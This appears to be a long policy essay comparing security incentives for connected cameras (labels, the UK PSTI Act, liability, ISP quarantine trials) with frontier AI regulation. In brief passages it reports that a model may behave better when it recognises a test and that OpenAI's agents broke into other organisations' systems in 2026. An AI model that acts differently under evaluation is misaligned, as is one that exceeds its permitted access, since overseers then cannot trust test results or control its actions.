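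Even a careful bank mostly protects itself, so it will test whether a model reveals account details but has little reason to test whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Reputation also depends on people learning from failures. A company that loses customers after a small leak can improve before the next one, but it may not get that chance after a large enough disaster. Reputation and business customers therefore make frontier AI safer in ordinary use than the device record would suggest, but they do much less to reduce the risk of rare disasters that mainly hurt other people.

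### Why cameras and not aircraft

Another objection is that anyone can choose an industry to suit their conclusion. Aircraft makers compete hard, and flying is very safe. Someone could cite aircraft to reassure people about AI, or connected cameras to alarm them.

Suppose there are twenty competitive industries in which buyers can't judge safety, and safety is poor in five of them, or a quarter. Looking only at cameras would suggest that competition always goes with poor safety in such industries, while looking only at aircraft would suggest that it never does. A fair survey would choose industries by their conditions before looking at their safety records. Without one, we can learn from connected devices how competition can make neglect worse, but we can't tell how often this happens.

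Aircraft are still a useful comparison under the rule about conditions. Passengers can't evaluate aviation software, as Askell and colleagues note, but flying is still safe, so hidden quality alone doesn't make a product unsafe. Unlike the hijacking of a camera for a botnet, a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported. Regulators must also approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, and cameras face no such requirement.

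Frontier AI developers, like aircraft makers, are few and rich, and a serious accident could ruin them. They can also harm many people who never bought anything from them, as camera makers can, and regulation is still new. Aviation engineers can often set a limit on how frequently a part may fail and test whether the part meets it, but Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can yet give robust assurances of this kind about AI systems. The aircraft industry became safe because it could measure and fix its faults, and cameras stayed unsafe although the fixes were known, so neither industry shows what companies do when they cannot yet make the product reliably safe.

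### How much of the third premise holds

The third premise is partly true. Frontier AI has both hidden quality and external costs, and its quality is harder to judge than a device's because even developers can't fully assess their own products. Thin margins and lack of skill, which caused much of the harm in the device market, are largely absent among the leading AI companies. Being first may be a greater advantage in AI, but the device market provides little evidence about the effects of that advantage.

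The premise fits self-hosted AI tools much better than it fits frontier models. Users can install these tools in minutes, leave them open to the internet and forget to update them, and most of the fixes are as well known as setting a unique password. For hosted frontier models, the device record is a reasonable warning that companies may neglect ordinary security work when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, but it is weak evidence about whether a company will release a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

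This could change if open-weight models caught up completely and developers had to compete mainly on price. The money for safety work would then come out of thin margins, as it did for camera makers, and more of that work would fall to companies that can't afford it.

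## Labels and disclosure as remedies

The fourth premise is that successful remedies worked by changing the conditions that had left security weak. The quality of both cameras and frontier models is hidden, and the most direct remedy is to make it visible. For a camera, this means a security label on the box. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are the system card, the developer's safety framework and grades from outside groups.

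### How a label should work

In the earlier camera example, security cost £2 and was worth £5 to buyers, but makers left it out because the boxes looked alike. If only secure cameras may carry a label, a maker earns £3 more on a labelled camera than on an unlabelled one.

Labelling works only if the label is accurate and buyers notice it. Suppose a camera maker expects 10,000 customers and testing for the label costs £20,000. The maker earns an extra £3 from each customer who notices the label and can sell its ordinary camera to everyone else, so it recovers the cost of testing if at least 6,667 customers notice. If one in five labelled cameras turns out to be insecure, buyers will pay only £4 more for a labelled camera and the extra profit falls to £2, so all 10,000 customers would have to notice the label.

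For a label to work, buyers must also care about security and bear some of the harm themselves. Better design or more publicity can make people notice a label, but neither gives them a reason to pay to protect strangers.

### What people choose in experiments

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested whether security labels affect which devices people choose. They recruited 3,000 UK adults online and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw one of seven labels and made 20 choices, ten for each of two products, such as a security camera and a smart thermostat. Every choice offered three devices and the option to buy none. The devices varied in whether they had the label, whether their features were standard or premium, and how much they cost, from a typical shop price to 40% more.

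The table shows how each label changed the odds that a participant would choose a device, compared with the same device without a label. The figures are averages across four products.

| Label | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Information label: long support period, no data sharing, security icon | × 5.46 |
| The same label without the icon | × 5.21 |
| Grade A, on a scale from A to G | × 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | × 3.09 |
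| Grade D | × 2.22 |
| Information label: short support period, shares data | × 2.09 |
| Grade G | × 0.84 |

If someone was equally likely to choose either of two cameras, adding the most effective label to one would make them choose it about 85% of the time. Premium features had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 11.8, which would raise the same even chance to about 92%.

More surprisingly, a device with a D, or with a label that admitted to short support and data sharing, was still about twice as attractive as an unlabelled one. Participants treated an unlabelled device almost as badly as one with a G. If real shoppers did the same, makers of mediocre cameras would have a good reason to join a voluntary scheme, and only the worst would stay out. But the researchers had explained the label to participants beforehand, and shoppers who have never heard of a label will not be suspicious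 when it is missing.

Johnson and colleagues also estimated that people would pay an average of £33.60 more for a security camera with one of the four most effective labels, on a base price of about £100. That is far more than the survey Ng cites would suggest, since consumers in it did not want to pay extra for security. The estimate is probably too high. The researchers warned participants that people tend to exaggerate in such studies, but nobody was spending their own money, and the label was one of only three things that differed between the devices. In a shop, a label would compete with brands, reviews and special offers.

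Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues have studied a more detailed privacy and security label. In a 2021 survey of 1,371 people, participants generally recognised which practices on the label were riskier, but this did not always make them less willing to buy, sometimes because the safer option was less convenient. In a 2023 experiment, 180 people who had a financial incentive to say truthfully what they would pay still put a significant premium on better security and privacy. They valued cloud storage that did not identify them the most and an extra login step the least. This suggests that people will pay more readily for their own privacy than for a measure that makes the device harder to take over.

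None of these experiments measured real purchases. BETA (2025), the Australian government's behavioural economics team, also got promising results from an experiment with device labels, and suggested working with a retailer to test whether labels affect what people buy. Singapore's labelling scheme has run long enough for someone to do such a study there.

People may also misjudge which label would help them. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to compare products using four label designs. The participants first expected the most detailed labels to be the most useful, but after using them they moved towards designs that took less effort. The US communications regulator, the FCC, tried to offer both detail and ease of use in its rule for a national label, *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024).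 Under the rule, the box carries a simple mark and a QR code that links to more detail in a public registry.

### National labels in late 2026

Singapore has run a graded label since 2020. Level 1 requires unique default passwords, a process for handling vulnerabilities and up-to-date software. Level 2 adds secure communications, secure storage of sensitive data and stronger login checks. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's public register, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, listed 516 products at about the same time. Recent labels last three years, so some of the 870 have probably expired.

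Neither number is a good measure of voluntary uptake, because every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1. The ten newest entries on the register were all routers, and nine were Asus models at Level 2. A few weeks later, the government announced that Level 2 would become compulsory, probably by the end of 2027. Asus may have wanted a better grade than its competitors, which is how a graded label is meant to raise standards, or it may have known that the rule was coming.

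According to Cybersecurity Magazine, officials judge the scheme by how many products are labelled, whether products move up the levels and how many consumers know about it. OpenGov Asia reported a survey from the scheme's early years in which about half of adults had heard of the label and half would consider buying a labelled device. These measures do not cover whether people actually buy labelled products or whether attackers take over fewer of them. In 2025 an international operation found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers, but the ministry did not say how many were labelled. Infection rates for Level 1 and Level 2 routers of the same age would be much more informative.

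To get Germany's IT Security Label, a maker declares that its product meets a published standard, and the federal cybersecurity agency checks that the declaration is plausible. This costs less than laboratory testing but gives buyers less assurance. According to CAICT, a Chinese research institute, Singapore has signed mutual recognition agreements on device security with Germany, Finland, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Such agreements spread the cost of qualifying over more sales. In the earlier example, a maker that could use the same £20,000 test in a second country of equal size would need a third of its customers to notice the label, instead of two thirds.

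The US Cyber Trust Mark is not yet on any product. The government announced it in July 2023, and the White House (2025) launched it in January 2025 with support from Amazon and Best Buy. In June 2025 the FCC paused the program over concerns about Chinese ties at UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen as lead administrator. Another administrator withdrew in August, the FCC noted. UL Solutions stepped down in December (Neenan, 2026).

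The FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator in April 2026. In August it conditionally approved two more organisations to handle applications, but conditionally approved organisations cannot yet authorise a label (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026). Basic details are still undecided, and in November the FCC asked for comments on the label's design, on renewals and on how to check products after they go on sale (Geller, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, 2026).

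Eligible companies may still hesitate to join the labeling program. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC refused to give participants a "safe harbor" from lawsuits. A maker that advertises its camera as secure and then suffers a breach could face a stronger legal claim than one that promised nothing. This risk discourages false advertising, but it may also keep out honest makers that know no product is perfectly secure. An industry coalition had earlier warned that the program was too complex and costly, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program*.

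National labels therefore have a thin record. The largest market has no labelled products after more than three years, and Singapore's scheme has its clearest effect on routers, for which it is legally required.

### Why Britain chose rules instead

Before Britain passed its device law, the government department DCMS compared a voluntary label, a compulsory label that would show buyers whether each product passed or failed, and a ban on products that failed. All three options used the same basic requirements on passwords, reporting flaws and updates. The table gives the ten-year estimates in 2019 prices.

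| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Range of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | £24.6m | £28.3m | £3.7m | −£28.4m to £140.1m |
| Compulsory label | £142.5m | £1,197.5m | £1,055.0m | −£446.3m to £6,435.2m |
| Minimum rules | £212m | £7,019.5m | £6,807.5m | £379.4m to £16,431.5m |

The voluntary label did badly because DCMS expected almost no manufacturers to use it. The department estimated that there were 170 manufacturers and assumed that only those already meeting the requirements would join. It put their share at 1.8%, based on how many had publicly pledged to follow the voluntary code. It also assumed, from research on food labels, that 10% of buyers would switch to a labelled product in the first year, rising to 19% in the tenth.

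These assumptions largely determine the result. If only companies that already comply join, the label cannot lead any company to improve a product, which is one of the main reasons to have a label. The estimate for the compulsory label also looks low. DCMS expected 90% of manufacturers to earn a positive label from 2025, so even buyers who ignored labels would usually have got a secure device. Yet the estimated benefit is only 17% of that from minimum rules. The department seems to have counted mainly the benefit from buyers who switched products because of the label.

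The case for rules holds up fairly well against this criticism. Rules were the only option with a positive result under the most pessimistic assumptions. The estimate for rules also leaves out the benefit to wider society, including botnet victims. Counting that benefit would probably strengthen the case for rules more than the case for labels, because rules do not depend on what buyers choose.

### When the harm falls on someone else

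Supporters of security labels hope to repeat the success of energy labels. Johnson and colleagues note that appliances became so much more efficient that regulators had to revise the grades to tell the best ones apart. But someone who buys an efficient fridge saves on their own electricity bill, while the owner of a camera saves very little by keeping it out of a botnet.

Higginbotham and Brookman (2023) argued in *Comments of Consumer Reports* that a label would also leave fewer devices for attackers to use against the country. This could happen if the same security feature protects both the owner and other people. In the earlier example, a buyer would not pay £2 for security just to avoid an expected loss of about £1 from a botnet. But if the feature also stops strangers from watching through the camera, and the buyer values that at £5, it is worth about £6 to the buyer, who will pay the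 £2 and unintentionally protect the botnet's victims.

A label can encourage buyers to pay for a feature that protects them, such as unique passwords, but not for one that protects only strangers, such as a limit on how much traffic a hijacked camera can send. A seal can require such a feature, so that buyers who want the seal's other protections pay for it too. But every extra requirement makes the seal more expensive to earn, and makers may decide that it isn't worth having.

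### Who reads a system card

AI developers disclose far more than camera makers do, but mostly in a form that ordinary users will not read. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages, while a shopper can take in a grade on a label in a second. Singapore is trying a shorter format. In July 2026 its media and communications regulator published guidelines for an "infocard" to help consumers use chatbots, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026). It is too early to know whether people will read these cards or choose differently because of them.

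Business customers have more reason to read the long version. But like the bank that tests a model mainly to protect itself, they have little reason to pay for outsiders' safety. A hospital might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards if stronger ones sometimes block legitimate questions about poisons or infections.

Investors are in a similar position because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $150 billion could cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion, and investors learn from its system card that the chance of this is 2% rather than 1%. The expected harm rises by $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss rises by only $1.5 billion. If releasing the model quickly would add $2 billion to the company's value, shareholders would still want the quick release. Disclosure would change their minds only if the increase in their own expected loss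 were larger than the gain.

The disclosures are also incomplete. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores developers out of 100 on their disclosures about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, so it does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The leading frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies disclose enough to avoid a bad reputation but have little incentive to lead on transparency.

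If that is right, public scores can shame the worst companies into saying more but are unlikely to start a competition among the best. A good transparency score also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a company could receive full marks for fully describing a dangerous one.

### Whether the measurements predict harm

The main requirements behind a basic device label are easy to connect to known attacks. Mirai broke in with factory passwords, so a camera without a factory password is safer from it. An AI developer's test results are harder to interpret. Models that researchers trained to sound warm made more errors in use but scored about as well as before on standard tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A system card can therefore report every result honestly and still mislead readers about how the model will behave.

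Developers can also make a card look better by testing less. Suppose one company runs 50 tests and reports five serious problems, while another runs ten and reports one. Both found problems in 10% of their tests, but a reader who counts problems will prefer the second company, which may have missed several. A device label avoids this because every product at the same level must meet the same requirements. A common set of tests would help with AI too, although developers might then train their models to pass those tests and neglect dangers the tests do not cover.

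A safety grade for a whole company depends on judgement as well as measurement. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave OpenAI a C+, the joint highest grade. The following summer OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. One incident cannot show that the grades are useless, especially since a C+ is a mediocre grade and a more secretive company might have hidden the same failure. But a customer who chose OpenAI for its grade would have had no warning of that weakness. Grades would be more useful if someone checked, over several years, whether companies with low grades had more serious incidents. This is difficult while few companies report incidents.

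System cards can also come too late. A system card describes a model that the developer is releasing, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during the company's own work. No customer could have avoided that harm by reading the card and buying something else. Disclosure helps with such risks only if it covers the company's security and monitoring and appears before the work begins.

Safety frameworks come closer to this because they set out what a company promises to do before it trains or releases a model. Their most useful readers are probably employees, journalists, researchers and regulators, who can compare the promises with the company's conduct. Outside researchers can criticise a change to a framework, as Williams and Freund did with Anthropic's, but they have no power to stop it.

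## Minimum rules, liability and clean-up as remedies

A security label works only by influencing what buyers choose, so it does little for people who never buy the product. Governments can also ban the sale of insecure devices or make companies pay for the damage those devices cause, and internet providers can help clean up infected devices. Each of these remedies has a counterpart in AI.

### How a common minimum removes the penalty for care

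In the earlier example, rivals had pushed the price of a camera down to £21, so a maker that spent £2 on security when the others didn't lost £1 on every sale. If the law requires security in every camera, all makers face the higher cost, the price rises to about £23 and each maker earns £1 per camera again. By the earlier estimates, the extra £2 saves the owner about £1 in botnet costs and the victims about £6.

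A common minimum also protects companies that take time to make their products secure. If every camera must have a working updater, a maker can spend six weeks finishing one without losing sales to a rival that skips it. Similarly, both companies in the two-developer game would gain from a rule requiring tests, although each would skip them if left to choose.

For a minimum security rule to work, breaking it must cost more than obeying it. A maker that saves £2 on each of 50,000 cameras by ignoring the rule gains £100,000. If the fine is £10 million, the expected fine exceeds that gain once the chance of being fined is above 1%. The threat of a fine is much weaker for a company that has no assets in the country and can return under another brand name.

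### What the device laws require

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act has applied to devices since 29 April 2024. Its three requirements cover passwords, flaw reporting and support periods. Makers must also say when someone who reports a flaw can expect a reply.

Only the password rule sets a minimum level of security. The other two are disclosure rules, and a maker could meet the one on updates by promising a single month of them. The three requirements come from the top three of the 13 guidelines in Britain's voluntary code, so a camera can comply with the law and still have poor encryption.

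According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, importers and retailers have duties too. This helps enforcement because a British shop is easier to punish than a factory abroad. The law leaves out medical devices, smart meters, car chargers and most laptops, among other products.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the law. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 for each day a breach continues. According to its *consumer connectable product security regulations*, OPSS can also order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and can prosecute a company that ignores the order.

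Australia's rules cover devices made from 4 March 2026 and match the British requirements. They exclude computers, tablets and smartphones.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, and makers will normally have to supply security updates for at least five years. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* lists the stages in which it takes effect. The chapter on the bodies that assess products has applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

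A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of €15 million or more, under the penalty article reproduced in Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024).

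Makers have had little detail to work from. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### What makers did before and after the British law

In early 2024, shortly before the law took effect, 17 of the 33 makers in DSIT's survey said all their products met the password rule. Nineteen published a way to report flaws for all their products, but only nine stated a support period for all of them. At least 85% of the makers thought they would probably meet each requirement by the deadline.

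DSIT's contractors also searched for public evidence about 70 companies. They found that 46% at least partly met the password rule. About a third published a way to report flaws, compared with 58% in the survey. The lower figure is probably closer to the rate for the whole market, because the search did not depend on companies agreeing to answer.

*Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (Advanced Television, 2024) reports a check made as the law took effect. SafeShark, a company that tests connected products, examined 124 of them within 24 hours and judged that 92, or 74%, did not comply. Only 41% of the makers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and about a quarter of the product websites gave a support date in the required form. SafeShark has a commercial interest in finding failures, and such a quick check must have relied heavily on websites and documents. A product can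 fail for a missing support date alone, so the result does not mean that three quarters of the devices had weak passwords.

The longest series of measurements covers vulnerability disclosure policies. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) counted how many makers of popular devices had such a policy, using best-seller lists from online shops around the world. The table compares the results with a projection that continues the average rise from 2018 to 2022.

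| Year | Makers with a policy | If the 2018–2022 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 40.2% |

By this comparison, the British law made no visible difference, because the share in 2025 was almost exactly what one would have predicted in 2022. But the researchers greatly expanded their list in 2023, and the share fell that year. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by about eight percentage points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate, so the law's apparent effect depends on which year the comparison starts from.

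The list also changes every year. In 2025 the researchers removed 35 makers that had closed or stopped selling connected devices and added 68 new ones, only 16 of which had a policy. Among the 423 makers that stayed on the list, 43% had a policy. New brands keep arriving without one, which holds the average down even as established makers improve.

The contents of the policies are better evidence that the British law had an effect. The law requires makers to say when they will respond to a report, and the share of makers with a policy that included such timelines more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, then reached 27.7% in 2025. A general trend towards disclosure policies would not obviously explain the doubling. Some of the new policies mention the British law or appear in the legal section of a website. The list of makers is global, so some of those without a policy may not sell in Britain.

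Panesar and colleagues also checked up to 15 popular makers at each of several large shops. Across the British shops, the share of makers with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. All 15 had one at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, but only nine did at Amazon's UK site, and at Tesco the share fell from 90% to 73%.

In American shops, the share of makers with such a policy rose much more, from 45% to 78%, although the United States had no national law requiring one for consumer devices. Makers may have put policies on their websites for Britain, which would have improved the American figures too. The researchers also changed their sample from 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 to only the top 15 in 2025, which would raise the share if the best-selling brands are also the most careful.

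A law is not the only way to get such policies. Of the 48 manufacturers of business equipment on a separate list, 44 had one, although the British law applies to consumer products. These companies may have been unusually large or careful to begin with, and their customers are more likely to ask about security.

A policy doesn't guarantee a secure product. The exercise company Peloton answered only 11% of flaw reports within the times that its reporting platform recommends. The web address for Tefal's policy in its product manuals no longer worked. Xiongmai planned to recall 4.3 million cameras from the American market after Mirai, according to *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017). The company has a policy with full timelines, and its cameras may be much better now, but the policy doesn't establish that they are.

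### Enforcement so far

In the year to March 2026, the regulator, OPSS, assessed more than 100 connected products and checked over 200 disclosure policies. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes this work as "building evidence for future enforcement". The report mentions no fines under the device law and gives no pass rate for the products.

OPSS's published list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has five entries, none under the device law. One concerned a network cable that burned more easily than its maker had declared.

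OPSS has enforced other product rules much more firmly. It inspected 28 makers of specially treated safety glass without warning and issued nine notices banning the supply of non-compliant products. In its guidance on the device law, OPSS promises to take account of how new the law is. That is reasonable at first, but after two years without a published penalty, a careless maker could decide that its chance of a fine is below 1%. The government may adjust the regime, since it was collecting businesses' views for a review in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

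### Making companies pay

Liability gives a maker a financial reason to improve security but lets it choose how. A camera maker that had to compensate botnet victims for their £6 expected loss would spend £2 on security to avoid it, and would still do so if it expected to pay only half, or £3.

In practice, victims have little chance of collecting. At the earlier figure of about $83 per device for the attack on Krebs, a maker of 500 of the devices would owe roughly $42,000, probably less than it would cost to identify the devices and sue a company abroad. The maker could also argue that a criminal, not the company, caused the damage.

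Some companies would be gone by then. In 2025, 35 makers left the disclosure list, about 8% of the previous year's total. At that rate, a third would leave within five years, although those that only stopped selling connected devices could still be sued.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends liability to software, including AI, by treating it as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, and a missing security update can count as a defect. But the directive protects individuals, so a company such as Dyn could not use it to recover lost business. In Britain, the Law Commission is reviewing product liability with digital technology in mind, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

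AI developers are in some respects easier to sue than camera makers, because there are few of them, they are rich, and their own records may show which model caused the damage. A regulator writing a minimum rule has to know which precaution works, while a court only has to decide who pays for the harm. The developer, which knows most about its model, can then look for the cheapest way to prevent such harm. This advantage of liability matters more for AI than for cameras.

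The weak point of liability is still that a developer cannot pay more than it is worth, and no court can collect compensation after a large enough disaster. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover, and would give insurers a reason to inspect developers in advance. It would not help much with a catastrophe whose losses exceed the insurer's funds.

### Cleaning up after sale

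A law about new products does not secure cameras that people already own. Recalls can reach some of them, but only if owners respond. In 2025 OPSS declared a national incident over more than 103,000 Haier tumble dryers that could catch fire, rejected the company's first repair and required it to contact customers. The owner of a hijacked camera that still works has very little reason to respond to a recall, unlike someone whose dryer could start a house fire.

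Internet providers can act without the device maker's help because they know which customer is using an infected address. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to home broadband networks. The researchers worked with a European provider to test ways of getting customers to clean up their devices.

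Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, whose members could reach only 41 permitted sites, such as webmail and online banking. If they tried to browse elsewhere, they saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. They could usually leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done. The second group received only an email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days.

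| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email notices had no detectable effect. Quarantine did, but its 92% clean-up rate exaggerates the effect because most infections ended without any help. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. Out of 100 infected customers, about 26 would have stayed infected without a notice, and quarantine cleaned up roughly 18 of those. The difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the groups were small.

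Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five had another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for so few reinfections. Restarting a device removes Mirai but leaves the factory password in place, and in the researchers' laboratory the malware returned within minutes. Many customers had also misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computers, which cannot clean a camera.

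The advice is hard to follow because the provider usually doesn't know which device is infected. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* notes that the provider can offer only generic instructions that try to cover every kind of device. In another survey, cited in *Am I Infected?* (2025), only four of 17 users with infected devices completed all the steps.

Providers also have little reason to do this work. They pay for the help desk and risk annoying their customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. The provider in the trial did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. It also acted only on reports from a non-profit security group, which detected about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' network telescope detected.

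In Japan, the government and internet providers look for vulnerable devices before criminals take them over. Based on an earlier Japanese programme, *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) questions whether providers have enough incentive to invest in the scheme. Quarantine works, but internet providers face the same problem of external costs as camera makers.

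An AI developer can clean up after a hosted model by changing the model or closing accounts. Providers could also warn or quarantine customers whose servers leave AI tools such as Ollama open to the internet. They would have to act quickly, because many of these servers are online for only a few days. Nobody is in a similar position to clean up after an open-weight model that someone runs privately.

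### Whether AI laws set a minimum

Most of the new AI rules require developers to describe their precautions, but only some require a particular level of safety. The table compares the main rules.

| Measure | Main duties | Does it set a minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Partly: developers must reduce risks, but the Act gives no measurable limit |
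| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents | Mostly disclosure, plus a duty to keep one's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Mostly disclosure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Not yet, and it is voluntary |

The EU AI Act's duties, which have applied since August 2025, come closest to a minimum rule because a developer that finds a serious risk must act on it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Act does not set a limit on how much risk may remain. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers set their own limits in advance and justify them, so two companies could accept different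 levels of risk from similar models.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which a system card published at release can miss. A company that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

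The size of the penalty matters too. If releasing a month early is worth $50 million to a developer, a fine of $1 million will not change its decision. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

New York's legislature originally passed a real minimum rule, a ban on releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Courts would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable" meant, but the ban would have applied to all developers, whatever they had promised.

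The White House accord could become a common minimum. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are set. Until those standards exist, an auditor can mostly check whether a company follows its own rules, and a company with weak rules may pass more easily than one with strict rules.

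### Why a password is easier to check than a model

An inspector can test the password rule by buying a few cameras of the same model. The model fails if the factory passwords are the same or increase in sequence from one camera to the next. The test costs little, two inspectors will nearly always agree on the result, and a pass is useful evidence about thousands of cameras.

"Safe to deploy" has no such test. The inspector has to decide which harms count and how often they may happen, then find failures that may be very rare. Suppose an AI model answers 10,000 dangerous requests correctly. If these were a random sample of the dangerous requests it will get, the inspector could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300 failures in a million. This is because the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests at a failure rate of *p* is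 (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Real attackers make this worse because they don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying different wordings until one works, then share it. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a camera can't pass a password test this way. A model with a perfect test result can therefore still fail often in use.

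The British device law avoided a similar problem by requiring a few things that an inspector could check, rather than a "secure camera". An AI law could likewise require developers to isolate agents from the internet unless the agents need access, monitor every training run in which a model can use tools, and complete a fixed set of tests before release. The first two requirements would have addressed much of the work that OpenAI had left unfinished before the 2026 break-ins. These rules would not make a model safe, just as a unique password does not make a camera secure, but no developer could gain time by skipping them.

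### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also agree on a minimum among themselves. In the two-developer game, a binding agreement to test would help both as much as a law would. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually lose from such deals.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

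The Supreme Court has rejected an argument much like the one for a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that the association could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. If AI developers agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous, a court could reject that justification for the same reason.

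Companies can usually develop shared safety tests legally if each remains free to decide when to release. They can also slow down separately, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because US law does not prohibit similar behaviour without an agreement. The dispute over the lawsuit is partly about whether public calls for a slowdown amount to an agreement.

A law is the safest route, because a company that obeys a common rule is not making a deal with its rivals, and companies are generally allowed to lobby for such a rule together. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough to protect shared tests, but it would probably not protect an agreement to stop training for six months, which is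 the kind of agreement that would do most to end a race.

### Whether the remedies worked for the expected reason

The fourth premise, that successful remedies worked by changing the conditions behind weak security, is only weakly supported. The password ban changes those conditions, because a maker that obeys it can no longer undercut its rivals by using a shared login. But no published figures show how many devices now comply, or whether attackers take over fewer of them. Makers seem to add what a law specifically requires to their disclosure policies, such as response times, but the share of makers with a policy has kept rising at much the same rate as before.

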